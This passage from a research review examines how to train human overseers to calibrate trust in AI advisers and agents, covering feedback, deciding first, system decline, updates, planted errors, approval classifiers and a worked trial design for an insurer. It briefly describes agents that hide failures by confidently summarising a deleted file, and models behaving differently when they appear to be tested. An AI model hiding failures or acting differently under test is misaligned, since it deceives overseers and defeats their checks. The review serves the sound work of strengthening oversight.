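| Did not learn them | 38% | not tested | 48% |

The first two rows of results come from separate experiments with 123 and 128 students. The last two come from a third experiment, in which Jones and colleagues randomly assigned 420 students to receive feedback or not. The table leaves out about half of these students, who saw only a one-line hint instead of having a discussion. In both comparisons, people relied less on an adviser with a bad record only if they had learned the right answers. Without feedback, an adviser that had been wrong four times in a row was about as convincing as one that had always been right.

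People without feedback doubted some of the adviser's wrong answers but don't seem to have concluded that the adviser itself was unreliable. In the third experiment, when the adviser disagreed with them during the first four discussions, they adopted its answer 81 percent of the time if it was right and 48 percent if it was wrong. In the second experiment, people rated the always-right adviser as making fewer errors than the other two, yet they relied on all three about equally.

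The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers, and every participant received feedback. People adopted an AI adviser's final answer 90 percent of the time if it had always been right and 55 percent if it had been right half the time. For human advisers, the figures were 51 and 45 percent, which are not significantly different. People adopted the AI's answer in 83 percent of first discussions where it disagreed with them. Jones and colleagues conclude that people's trust in these systems starts high and falls only with evidence of errors. An onboarding sequence without feedback would probably leave that initial trust unchanged.

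Feedback can also make people easier to mislead. In the third experiment, the adviser's final answer was always wrong, and the person had started out confident and right. After four correct answers from the adviser with feedback, 67 percent of people gave up their own right answer. Without feedback, 38 percent did so after the adviser had been equally accurate. Jones and colleagues did not test this particular difference, but people probably believed the wrong answer because feedback had confirmed that the adviser's earlier answers were all correct.

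Adjusting to an adviser's record in this way changes how suspicious people are overall, but not how well they tell right answers from wrong ones. In the fourth experiment, after four rounds of feedback, the AI persuaded people 78 percent of the time when its final answer was right and 63 percent when it was wrong, a difference just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06).

These were short sessions with no reward for accuracy, mostly with students, and the advisers argued for false answers on purpose. People might be more careful at work. Feedback may not always be enough. In Holland and Neyedli's colour task, people's trust didn't follow the aid's accuracy even when they got feedback on every image.

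### When to reveal the answer

During practice, the best time to reveal the right answer is probably after the overseer has made her final decision and before she starts the next case. If she sees it earlier, she can't practise judging the output. If she sees it much later, she may have forgotten what made the output look right or wrong. Mozannar and colleagues' four-stage lessons also give feedback straight after the attempt.

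Jones and colleagues gave feedback after every question, while Yin and colleagues gave only a summary after 20 cases. Both methods changed how much people relied on the AI, but neither team compared them. A summary is enough to teach overseers the AI's error rate, but not the kinds of cases it gets wrong, because an overseer who learns that 16 of 20 predictions were right doesn't know which four were wrong.

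In a practice session, the overseer could see the right answer after each case, along with whether the system was right and any sign that could have warned her of an error. At the end, she could see how often she accepted wrong outputs and rejected right ones.

The practice set should also contain at least one wrong output that looks convincing. Otherwise, feedback will confirm a perfect record, as it did for the people in the third experiment who then gave up right answers. The designer can choose these cases in advance and check in a pilot that overseers find them convincing.

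Once real work begins, the same feedback may slow people down or be available only for some cases. A designer could send overseers a weekly review of a few of their own decisions whose outcomes are now known. The review should cover outputs they rejected as well as ones they accepted, so that they also see any good work they discarded.

### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

Having people commit to their own answer before they see the AI's can also reduce over-reliance. Researchers call this a cognitive forcing function because it makes people think about the case. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested such designs in 2021. According to Ventura and colleagues, committing first reduced over-reliance and could improve the joint performance of person and AI. Chu and colleagues add that people preferred less demanding designs, even though they performed worse with them.

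Deciding first is sensible protection against anchoring, but it doesn't make people immune to a persuasive system. Everyone in the experiments by Jones and colleagues answered each question before hearing from the adviser, and in the third experiment their average confidence on the last question was 95 percent. The adviser still talked many of them out of a right answer. Deciding first may have helped somewhat, but the experiments had no comparison group that heard the advice before answering.

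It can also make people cling to their first answer, and overconfident people are especially likely to reject good advice. In Jones and colleagues' data, people were wrong on 45 percent of the answers they gave with at least 90 percent confidence. The researchers had chosen hard questions, so this probably exaggerates how overconfident people are in general. Still, it shows that confidence can be a very poor guide to when to overrule an AI.

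A short calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a question has two possible answers, the AI is right with probability a, the overseer is right with probability h, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, one of them must be right, and the chance that it is the AI is:

a × (1 − h) ÷ [a × (1 − h) + h × (1 − a)]

If the AI is right 80 percent of the time and the overseer 70 percent, the AI is right in 63 percent of their disagreements. But if the overseer believes she is right 90 percent of the time, she will estimate that the AI is right in only 31 percent of them. She would then keep her own answer whenever they disagreed, unless something about the case changed her mind. Telling her the AI's accuracy again wouldn't help, because she already knows it.

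An overseer needs to know her own accuracy. This is easy to measure if she answers before seeing the AI's answer during practice, since every case then produces her answer, the AI's answer and the right one. The feedback screen in Yin and colleagues' experiments showed people their own accuracy next to the model's. An exploratory analysis suggested that people trusted the model more if it had done better than they had, unless it had fallen far short of its stated accuracy. That comparison is reasonable, and a designer can make it informative by giving overseers enough cases. With only ten cases, someone who is right 70 percent of the time has about a 15 percent chance of getting nine or ten right.

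Comparing overall accuracy is too crude to settle individual cases, because an overseer who is less accurate than the AI overall may be more accurate on types of cases where the AI is weak. If there are enough practice cases, the results should therefore show the overseer's accuracy and the AI's for each type, so that she learns when to keep her own answer.

It isn't yet clear how deciding before seeing an AI's advice interacts with what people read about the AI's accuracy. *Anchor-In-The-Loop* (Suffel, 2026) describes an experiment designed to test this. People will make repeated forecasts in an aviation-based task, seeing the AI's advice before or after they make their own forecast, with or without a warning about its accuracy.

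For many jobs, overseers would take too long to write a complete answer before seeing the model's. A programmer who had to write her own version of every change would have no reason to use a coding agent. Before reading the agent's code, she could instead write down what a correct change must do and how she would test it. This keeps some of the benefit of deciding first, because the code can't influence her choice of tests. The experiments on deciding first don't show how well this shorter step works, though. A designer could require full answers during practice and the shorter step in real work.

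### When nobody can supply the right answer

Quick feedback is often impossible outside a laboratory. Jones and colleagues point out that people usually ask an AI about things they don't know. The results of financial or career advice may take years to appear, and a failed business decision could have many causes. Some historical and political questions never get a definite answer.

Without feedback, an overseer may judge the system by how often it agrees with her. This can work if she knows the subject well. Suppose again that each question has two possible answers and that errors are independent. An overseer who is right 90 percent of the time will agree with a 90-percent-accurate system on 82 percent of cases and with a 60-percent-accurate system on 58 percent, a difference she could notice. An overseer who is right half the time will agree with either system on 50 percent of cases, so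 she can't use agreement to judge which is more accurate.

The students in Jones and colleagues' first three experiments were close to that second position. In the first two experiments, about 49 percent of their initial answers were right. The researchers also had the adviser agree with each student on exactly half of the first four questions. Jones and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people could sometimes judge a human adviser's quality without feedback, for example when the adviser's guesses were wildly implausible. Experienced overseers may therefore do better than these students. But agreement can also mislead experts if they and the system tend to make the same mistakes.

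A designer has several ways to provide at least some feedback:

| Situation | What the designer can do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The answer arrives late | Practise on old cases whose outcomes are now known | The current system or its users may have changed |
| Only part of the output is checkable | Give feedback on that part, such as a quotation or a calculation | Accuracy there may not reflect the rest |
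| The answer depends on expert judgment | Have several experts answer independently, and show where they disagree | The experts may share a mistake |
| No reference answer exists | Plant an error in an otherwise acceptable output | It tests only the kinds of error the designer thought of |

Jones and colleagues compared authoritative feedback with no feedback, so their results don't show how well these substitutes work. Planted errors seem the most widely useful. A summary of a long meeting has no single right version, but a designer who changes a date or reverses a decision in the summary knows the result is wrong. Some practice outputs should contain no planted error, and someone should check those carefully, since the system may have made its own errors.

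Feedback based on expert judgment needs more care. If four of five specialists would reject an output, an overseer can learn from that, as long as the designer presents it as a majority opinion. If the specialists split three to two, it would be better to show the disagreement than to mark her decision right or wrong, because she may otherwise learn to distrust a defensible output.

If none of these methods is possible, the overseer should not check less just because the system seems to have been doing well, since without feedback she has little evidence that it has. The organisation could set a fixed share of outputs for close review and raise that share where a missed error would do serious harm. It could also have a second person examine some outputs without seeing the first overseer's decision. Disagreements between the two would at least show which cases need a better answer than either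 can give alone.

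## Whether calibration carries over to later work

An overseer can finish onboarding with an accurate picture of a system and still rely on it too much or too little a few months later. The system may get worse, the vendor may replace the model, or she may start using it for different work or stop checking it as closely.

### When the system gets worse

A medical AI can start to fail without an obvious fault, for example when a clinic changes its recording equipment. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested whether physicians would notice. They asked 48 physicians to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, using recommendations supposedly from an AI with 96 percent accuracy. The recommendations were right on nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten,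 five of the ten after that, and none of the last ten. For the last ten, the on-screen picture of the sound also came from a different recording than the audio, as an extra sign that something was broken.

As the AI got worse, the physicians' accuracy fell from 81 to 58 percent. After the first ten recordings they were more accurate than the AI, so they were rejecting some of its bad advice, but they did worse than physicians who judged the same recordings unaided. Every recommendation in the last block was wrong and there were only two possible answers, so 58 percent accuracy means the physicians gave the AI's wrong answer 42 percent of the time.

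Only six of the 48 mentioned afterwards that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether anything about it had changed, 18 said they had noticed a decline.

Half of the physicians classified each recording before they saw the AI's answer, and could then change their minds. Deciding first did not help. In the last block, these physicians scored 52 percent, while those who saw the AI's answer first scored 65 percent. The difference in how the two groups' accuracy changed over the session was statistically significant. But scores in the last block varied so much that chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in 11, so the trial is weak evidence that deciding first does harm.

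Deciding first should at least have made the AI's decline easier to see. If a physician is right 80 percent of the time unaided and her errors are unrelated to the AI's, she will agree with it on about seven of the first ten recordings and only two of the last ten. But when they disagree, she knows only that one of them is wrong, and many physicians seem to have blamed themselves. Their confidence in their unaided answers fell sooner than their trust in the AI, even though their unaided accuracy stayed about the same. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96 percent accuracy made physicians doubt their own judgment instead of the AI's. The physicians also never saw the right answers, which people often need before they can recognise a bad adviser.

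More than a third of the "physicians" were final-year medical students, although experience made no difference to the results. The AI also went from good to useless within 40 cases. A real decline would often be slower and less complete, and so probably harder to notice.

A system that starts with a perfect record can leave people just as vulnerable to its later errors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to establish the product's credibility, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong. The review reports that the least experienced radiologists rated 80 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 percent when it was wrong. For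 the most experienced, the figures were 82 and 46 percent. Every radiologist saw the ten correct suggestions, so the experiment can't show how much they contributed to the later errors. Still, a designer who fills onboarding with successes creates much the same situation.

An individual overseer, even an attentive one, can easily miss a decline in a system's accuracy. If the error rate rises from 3 to 10 percent, she can expect two errors in the next 20 outputs she checks instead of fewer than one, and she has a 12 percent chance of seeing none. A hospital that pools 1,000 outputs can expect 100 errors instead of 30. Schlicker and colleagues argue that hospitals and developers should share responsibility for detecting malfunctions because they can monitor a system across many patients.

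Onboarding can still prepare overseers to report a suspected decline in the system's performance. A designer could include practice in which the system gets worse, reveal the right answers afterwards, and explain whom to tell if the same thing seems to happen at work. The lesson should make clear that a run of disagreements with the system is worth reporting even if the overseer isn't sure who is right.

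### From one task to another

Many people now use one model for several kinds of work, and their experience with one kind affects what they expect on the next. In the three-task experiment by Biswas and colleagues, the simulated AI was right 30 percent of the time when checking grammar, 60 percent when planning trips and 90 percent when answering questions about pictures. The order of the tasks varied between participants. When a participant's estimate of the AI's accuracy was 10 points higher at the end of one task, their estimate at the start of the next was about 3 points higher.

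Suppose one person finishes the picture questions believing that the AI is right 85 percent of the time, and another finishes the grammar task believing it is right 40 percent of the time. The first would start the trip planning with an estimate about 13 points higher than the second. According to the experiment's figures on how beliefs affect reliance, this could raise the chance of letting the AI answer from 50 to about 56 percent. The effect is fairly small, but it may take a while to wear off, because people's beliefs moved only about half as far after each result as the Bayesian benchmark did.

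Some of the link could come from people who give everything high ratings. But that habit can't explain why people's starting estimates were also higher after tasks where the AI was more accurate, since the tasks came in random order and this analysis left out people's reported beliefs.

Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over as a departure from rationality, because their benchmark starts each task afresh. This seems too strict. The same system does all three tasks, so seeing it do one well is some reason to expect more of it on another. Carry-over becomes a mistake when people expect the system's accuracy on two tasks to be more alike than it is. Participants could not have known that an AI that was excellent with pictures would be poor at grammar, but a designer often knows such things and can tell the overseer.

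A general opinion of a system seems to carry over more easily than the skill of checking it. In the life-support simulation, practice on missed faults didn't help students catch wrong diagnoses. An overseer who moves to a new task may therefore keep her old level of suspicion but not know what to look for. A team that has used a model to write code and now wants it to draft contracts needs an error rate for contracts and new practice cases.

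Overseers' starting estimates also differ. In the three-task experiment, starting estimates were about 8 points higher for each extra point on a five-point scale of general trust in automation. A designer could ask each overseer for an estimate before the first case of a new task, then show the measured figure next to it.

### After an update

An update that makes an AI more accurate overall can make its overseers worse at judging when to trust it. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) describes a doctor who has learned over a year of working with an AI that she can trust its advice on elderly patients. If a new version makes more mistakes on those patients, she will keep accepting advice that she should now check. Ordinary retraining largely does not account for what users have learned about the old version, and the paper treats accuracy and compatibility with that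 knowledge as goals that developers have to trade off.

Suppose the AI advises on 400 elderly patients and 600 younger ones, and the update changes its errors as follows.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on elderly patients | 12 | 55 |
| Errors on younger patients | 88 | 15 |
| Overall accuracy | 90% | 93% |
| Errors let through if she checks only younger patients | about 30 | 58 |
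| Errors let through if she checks only elderly patients | about 90 | 26 |

These figures assume she catches 80 percent of the errors among the patients she checks. If she keeps her old habit after the update, she lets through nearly twice as many errors, even though the AI makes fewer. If she learns to check the elderly patients instead, she lets through fewer errors than before while checking less.

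An organisation can anticipate this by running both versions on the same past cases before it switches. Overall accuracy matters less than the cases that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. If those cases cluster in a group that overseers can recognise, they need a new lesson on it, with one or two of the new failures as practice. Lessons about groups where nothing has changed can stay. The organisation should also withdraw any warning that no longer applies, or overseers will waste time on it.

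Some updates change the overseer's job as well as the system's errors. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced such a change to its coding agent on several subscription plans. The agent used to ask users to approve each action. It now sends its actions to a classifier, which blocks those it flags as dangerous. An overseer who had practised judging individual commands would now need to practise reviewing finished work and learn what the classifier tends to miss.

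### Planted errors during work

Practice on failures helps overseers catch the first real failure, but real work may contain so few errors that nobody can tell whether the effect has lasted. Organisations can find out by planting known errors among real outputs. Airports do this with baggage screeners, using software that adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. Mitchell and colleagues recommend the same for people who oversee AI agents. Someone who misses the planted errors could take a break, switch to other work or repeat the training.

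Judging how well an overseer catches errors requires a fair number of planted ones. If she catches eight out of ten, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 44 to 97 percent. If she catches 40 out of 50, the range narrows to between 66 and 90 percent.

A single missed error is weak evidence that an overseer has become worse at catching them. Suppose an organisation instead repeats the lesson for anyone who misses at least three of her last five planted errors. An overseer who still catches 80 percent of errors would have about a 6 percent chance of getting an unnecessary lesson, while one whose rate has dropped to 40 percent would have a 68 percent chance of getting the lesson she needs.

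Planted errors need to resemble the system's own. If they contain odd wording, overseers will learn to spot the wording, and their scores will overstate how well they catch real errors. Before anyone acts on an output, the organisation must remove any planted errors that the overseer missed. It should also include some outputs it knows are right, so that it can measure under-reliance.

Mitchell and colleagues warn that this kind of monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers may reuse the data to evaluate staff. Overseers would then have a reason to look for planted errors and neglect the rest of their work. It would be better to use the results only for training and to tell overseers so.

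Overseers can also lose the skill they need to recognise errors. Mitchell and colleagues therefore recommend that overseers regularly do the underlying task without AI. A pathologist could estimate the tumour share on a few slides each week before seeing the software's figure. This would keep her in practice and give the laboratory an up-to-date measure of her own accuracy.

### Prompts triggered by signs of misplaced trust

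An organisation could also step in when an overseer's behaviour suggests she has become too trusting. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for people who review faster while approving just as often, or who stop asking for information when the stakes rise. These signs are ambiguous, because people also get faster as they get better at a job.

In *CRiDiT*, Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026) built a chatbot designed to detect misplaced trust during use. It keeps one score for the user's trust, based mainly on whether they accept its answers, and another for its own trustworthiness. When the scores differ by more than a set amount, the chatbot shows a warning, and the underlying model may also receive an instruction to correct or explain its answer. Fifteen people used the chatbot for hiring, financial or legal tasks, in 144 recorded steps. Without their knowledge, a researcher inserted flaws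 into some answers, scored the chatbot's trustworthiness by hand and chose when to send the extra instructions.

When the chatbot classed people as too trusting, just warning them to verify the output left their trust score unchanged on 21 of 26 steps. Corrected answers narrowed the gap between that score and the chatbot's trustworthiness score all six times. But a correction automatically raises the trustworthiness score, so the gap can close even if the person has learned nothing. In three of the six cases, the person's trust score went up as well.

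The chatbot was also poor at judging when to step in. Ding and colleagues set its initial trustworthiness to 0.925, the underlying model's score on a general knowledge test, so it classed all 15 people as too distrustful before they had asked it anything. At the intended thresholds, it would have called for action on 103 of the 144 steps. Overseers prompted that often will probably start to ignore the prompts.

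Srinivasan and Thomason had more success with prompts that depended on trust, but their participants rated their trust after every problem, which few overseers would tolerate at work. Missed planted errors are probably a better trigger for the prompts, because they show directly that an overseer has accepted wrong outputs, and nobody has to infer how she feels about the system.

### Approving an agent's actions

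An agent carries out a task in many steps, such as running commands and editing files. If each step is right 99.5 percent of the time and errors are independent, a 100-step task has a 39 percent chance of at least one error. An overseer who approves every step will still find nearly all of them correct, and people tend to miss problems that rarely appear.

Users of Anthropic's coding agent approved 97 percent of its requests for permission. Most of those requests were presumably harmless, so the figure doesn't show that users were careless. To test whether people would catch a harmful request, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's classifier blocked 89 percent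 of the same commands.

Anthropic used these results to justify a change to its own product. The testers also had less to lose than real users because they weren't working on their own projects. Anthropic didn't report how often the testers rejected harmless commands, so it is unclear whether long sessions made them worse at recognising danger or just more willing to approve everything.

Even so, the earlier rule for when a check is worthwhile suggests that asking for approval at every step is often a poor use of attention. Suppose one command in 1,000 is destructive, an overseer catches 13.6 percent of these, and each request takes her five seconds to read. Reading them all is worthwhile only if a missed destructive command would set work back by more than about ten hours. Now suppose the agent asks about only the 50 riskiest commands in each 1,000, and these include nine-tenths of the destructive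 ones. Reading those requests is worthwhile if a missed destructive command would set work back by more than about 34 minutes. The overseer might also catch a larger share, since she would have fewer requests to read.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly concludes that people can't approve every action in a long chain. It recommends that people make decisions at defined points, chosen according to how risky, reversible and sensitive the action is.

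The requests also have to contain information the overseer can use. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and files. In 80 of them, users had let actions go ahead without review, and in 31 the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files. A command to run a setup script looks routine, for example, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains. Practice would not help an overseer judge that command from its name alone.

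### How checking changes with experience

Programmers seem to approve more of an agent's work as they get used to it. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) analysed 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code from AI agents in public software projects. Reviewers approved 27.9 percent of submissions in the earliest tenth of their reviews and 42.4 percent in the latest tenth. A simpler comparison of each person's earlier and later reviews gives a smaller rise, from 30.1 to 36.8 percent. Over the same months, reviewers in these projects became less likely to approve code written by people, so they hadn't become more lenient in general.

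The reviewers also wrote 22 percent fewer comments per review. Yu and colleagues think this points to habituation, with reviewers inspecting the code less. However, reviewers have less to say about good code, so comments would also fall if the agents had improved, and the agents did receive updates during the study. Approvals rose more with the number of reviews a person had done than with the date, which counts somewhat against better agents as the explanation. But without a measure of the code's quality, the study can't show whether the extra approvals were mistakes.

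Anthropic's usage data suggest that experienced users may supervise AI agents differently from newer ones. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that newer users of its coding agent let it run without approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, compared with more than 40 percent among people who had used it about 750 times. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to stepping in when something goes wrong.

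That may be partly right, but interrupting an agent isn't the same as catching its errors. About a third of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, while 17 percent happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. An agent that no longer stops for approval also gives people more reason to interrupt it. People who stay for 750 sessions may have differed from other users from the start.

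If overseers are going to stop approving individual steps, onboarding should prepare them for what they will do instead. Practice with permission requests won't teach someone to notice that an agent has spent 20 minutes on the wrong problem.

### Practising on work that is hard to check

An overseer often can't verify everything an agent did, so she relies on shortcuts. Mitchell and colleagues describe experienced developers who assume that an agent will do what its plan says, and that code is correct if it passes its tests. These assumptions often hold, which makes the exceptions good practice cases. One could show an agent that departs from its plan halfway through, and another could show code that passes every test but leaves out a requirement.

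A third useful case is an agent that hides a failure. Mitchell and colleagues suggest testing agents with impossible tasks, such as summarising a deleted file, to see whether they admit they can't do them. An overseer could practise on a confident summary of such a file and learn to compare an agent's report with the record of its actions. A model may behave differently when it appears to be under test, so its practice cases may not represent its later work. Examples from real use are therefore safer than staged ones.

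The practice should measure how many errors overseers find, because their speed and confidence can be misleading. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three studies of people checking the work of an agent that operates a computer. With the usual list of steps and summaries, people missed small but important errors. With a new display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, they found errors faster and felt more confident, but were not meaningfully more accurate.

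An organisation can give an agent more freedom for one type of action at a time. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends keeping a separate record for each type, and always asking for confirmation before destructive actions such as deleting a branch of code. It mentions a proposal to relax approval once people accept about 95 percent of an agent's actions unchanged, but notes that no measurement supports that figure. A high approval rate may only mean that the overseer has stopped reading what she approves. If she approves more actions unchanged while the team undoes more of them later, the agent should not get more freedom, and the overseer probably needs another round of practice.

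## A complete sequence and how to test it

Researchers have mostly tested the parts of an onboarding sequence separately, so a designer who combines them has to test the combination. The following example shows one way to do this. The insurer, its AI and all the figures about them are invented.

A health insurer uses an AI to read claims and draft a decision on each one. Claims handlers, who are the overseers, either approve the draft or reject it and decide the claim themselves.

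| Type of claim | Share of the work | Drafts that are right | Wrong drafts per 1,000 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 70% | 99% | 7 |
| Several documents | 25% | 92% | 20 |
| Foreign currency | 5% | 60% | 20 |
| All claims | 100% | 95.3% | 47 |

Foreign-currency claims are only one in 20 claims but account for 43 percent of the wrong drafts. A handler who rejected every draft on these claims would discard 30 right ones to catch 20 wrong ones, so she should learn to check them instead.

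Suppose a check catches 80 percent of errors, and a wrong decision takes two hours to fix. Ignoring false alarms, it is worth spending up to 38 minutes checking a foreign-currency claim, nearly eight minutes on a claim with several documents, and about one minute on a routine claim.

### The sequence

Before the first session, each handler decides 20 old claims without the AI. This shows the designer which mistakes handlers make on their own. The handler then reads an opening statement:

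> We tested the system on our own past claims. Its drafts were correct on 99 percent of routine claims, 92 percent of claims with several documents and 60 percent of claims in a foreign currency. It often converts foreign currencies at the exchange rate from the day the claim arrived instead of the day of treatment. When a claim has several documents, it sometimes pays the same bill twice or misses a letter. Correcting a wrong decision takes about two hours, while rejecting a correct draft wastes about ten minutes. The practice claims contain far more errors than you will see at work.

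The insurer needs enough past claims of each type to support these figures. If it tested only 50 foreign-currency claims and 30 drafts were right, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 46 to 72 percent.

The practice consists of 24 claims, 10 of which have wrong drafts. The first eight form four matched pairs, two about foreign currency and two about multiple documents. In one pair, both claims are for hospital bills in Swiss francs. The first draft is right because the exchange rate hardly moved between treatment and claim, but the second is wrong because the rate moved a lot. The handler can learn from this pair to check the rate when a claim comes long after treatment.

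The AI's drafts are right for ten of the other 16 claims and wrong for six. The wrong drafts include one on a routine claim, one that looks convincing and one that fails to mention a missing document. The designer avoids long runs of errors and ends with three ordinary claims that the AI got right. Handlers do the pairs and eight of the 16 claims on the first day, and the other eight a few days later.

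On each claim, the handler makes her own decision, sees the draft, and then approves or rejects it, noting what she checked and what she found. She then sees the right decision and any sign that could have warned her of an error. She loses 12 points for each wrong draft she approves and one point for each right draft she rejects, because the first mistake wastes 12 times as much time. At the end of each day, she sees her own accuracy next to the AI's for each type of claim.

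Some practice claims also include a flip task, a question that the handler can't answer by copying the draft. The idea comes from Trattner's *Verification Learning Theory* (2026). A flip task lists several changes to the evidence and asks which one would change the right answer. For example, a handler could see a correct draft and have to say whether an earlier treatment date, a different ward or a longer doctor's letter would change the payment. To answer, she has to work out what the payment depends on. Trattner's theory predicts that people learn mainly from the checks they make themselves, whether because the task requires them or because they doubt the AI. So far, Trattner has supported the theory with simulations, not an experiment.

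After the last practice claim, the handler looks through a record of 1,000 ordinary drafts with the 47 wrong ones marked. She then predicts how many of the next 100 drafts of each type will be wrong. Her predictions should be about 1, 8 and 40.

The evidence for these choices is uneven. In the table, "supported" means that experiments with people found the intended effect, even if the experiments were small or used a different kind of system.

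| Choice | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Measure handlers' unaided accuracy first | Untested with people | Simulated teaching lost most of its benefit without this information |
| State accuracy for each type of claim | Contested | Lessons about regions improved results on one task but not on another |
| Start with matched pairs | Untested | The closest experiment changed several things at once |
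| Mix right and wrong drafts afterwards | Untested | Experiments mostly compared good starts with bad ones |
| Practise on each important kind of failure | Supported | It worked in process control, but may not carry over to language models |
| Decide before seeing the draft | Contested | It reduced over-reliance in some experiments but didn't protect physicians from a failing AI |
| Ask flip questions | Untested | Only a theory and simulations support them |
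| Give the right answer after each claim | Supported | People relied less on a bad adviser only when they learned the right answers |
| Leave a few days between sessions | Untested with overseers | Research on memory generally favours spacing |
| Show the real error rate after practice | Untested | The argument for it is mathematical |

### The trial

The insurer randomly assigns handlers to one of three groups. The first goes through the planned sequence. The second gets the same statement, claims, feedback and practice time, but sees the claims in random order. The third reads the statement and then spends the same amount of time on unrelated work.

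The third group is needed because the other two might do equally well, which could mean that practice helped both or neither. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (Trattner, 2026) recommends similar comparisons, one with active practice and one with no additional practice, for studying what people retain from working with an AI.

Comparing the first two groups tests only the order of the claims. To test whether the choice of claims matters, the insurer would need another group that practises on 24 ordinary claims picked at random. Such a set would contain about one wrong draft on average, and nearly a third of such sets would contain none.

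All the groups then take the same kind of test, made up of 40 claims that nobody has seen in practice. Ten of the claims have wrong drafts, preferably with real errors from the AI's past work. Four of these are foreign-currency claims, four are claims with several documents and two are routine claims. The other 30 have correct drafts and include all three types of claim. Each handler gets a different selection from a larger pool, so that the result doesn't depend on ten particular errors.

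*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), a study of people learning to sort images into two categories, is a useful model for such a test. Its final phase used 180 images in random order, after two earlier phases of 100 each. The researchers removed images from the pool after using them, except for 20 that appeared in every phase. They also showed 40 of the final images twice to measure how consistently people judged them. The insurer could repeat a few claims in the same way. If handlers often reverse their own decisions, some of the change after practice may be ordinary inconsistency.

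Handlers get no feedback during the test because feedback would teach every group and could hide the effect of practice. In the life-support simulation, a single missed fault nearly hid that effect. Even without feedback, the test gives handlers more practice, so a large trial could have some people skip the first test to see whether taking it affects their later results.

Six weeks later, everyone takes a second test with 40 new claims. A handler's practice scores can't replace this test. Trattner cites research showing that performance during practice doesn't reliably indicate what people retain, and that easy, accurate practice can teach less than harder practice.

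Handlers who share an office may tell each other what they learned, which would make the groups look more alike. The insurer should ask them not to discuss the practice claims until the second test is over.

### What one handler's score can show

Over both tests, each handler judges 20 wrong drafts. Suppose she approves four of them, so her measured over-reliance is 20 percent. The Wilson method gives a 95 percent interval for her true rate:

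[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is 0.2, n is 20 and z is 1.96, so the interval is (0.296 ± 0.200) ÷ 1.192, or about 8 to 42 percent. The insurer can't certify her on this evidence, because she may be an excellent overseer or miss two errors in five.

Lengthening the test narrows the interval only slowly. If the insurer wants to be confident that a handler's over-reliance is below 25 percent, a handler who approves 4 of 40 wrong drafts would pass, because her interval runs from 4 to 23 percent. A handler who approves 20 percent of wrong drafts would need to judge about 300 of them before the top of her interval fell below 25 percent. At the AI's normal error rate, she would see that many in about 6,400 claims.

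A short test can still identify people who clearly need help. If someone approves 14 of the 20 wrong drafts, the interval for her true approval rate on wrong drafts is 48 to 85 percent, so the insurer has good reason to give her more practice. For everyone else, it can combine the test results with results from errors planted in later work. It can judge the sequence by how whole groups perform.

### How many people the trial needs

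Suppose that handlers who only read the statement approve 40 percent of wrong drafts, and the insurer wants to detect a fall to 25 percent. It wants an 80 percent chance of finding a fall of that size if it is real (80 percent power), using the usual 5 percent threshold for statistical significance. If every judgment were independent, each group would need this many:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

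With p₁ = 0.40 and p₂ = 0.25, this is 7.84 × 0.4275 ÷ 0.0225, or about 150 judgments per group.

Fifteen handlers judging ten wrong drafts each would produce 150 judgments, but that isn't enough. Some handlers approve more wrong drafts than others, so ten judgments from one person tell the insurer less than one judgment each from ten people. If each person judges m wrong drafts and the correlation between her judgments is r, the number of judgments has to grow by a factor of:

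1 + (m − 1) × r

If each handler judges ten wrong drafts and the correlation is 0.2, the factor is 2.8. Each group then needs 420 judgments, or 42 handlers. With 20 wrong drafts each, a group would still need 36 handlers, and no number of drafts would bring that below 30. If a quarter of handlers might miss the second test, the insurer should recruit 56 per group to keep 42 with ten drafts each.

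These numbers suit a comparison between practice and no practice. Putting the same claims in a better order will probably make less difference than practising at all. Detecting a fall from 30 to 25 percent would take about 350 people per group, which is more than most insurers could spare. If a trial with 42 people per group found no difference between the planned and random orders, it would not show that order doesn't matter. Several organisations could pool their results to find out, and a single insurer could use either order in the meantime.

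### Detecting suspicion without discrimination

A fall in over-reliance from 40 to 25 percent could mean that handlers have become more discerning or just more suspicious. The table below shows two outcomes after practice with the same over-reliance. For simplicity, the rates are the same for all types of claim.

| | No practice | More suspicious | More discerning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance | 40% | 25% | 25% |
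| Under-reliance | 5% | 11% | 5% |
| Discrimination (d′) | 1.9 | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| Wrong drafts approved per 1,000 claims | 19 | 12 | 12 |
| Right drafts discarded per 1,000 claims | 48 | 105 | 48 |
| Hours lost to mistakes | 46 | 41 | 31 |

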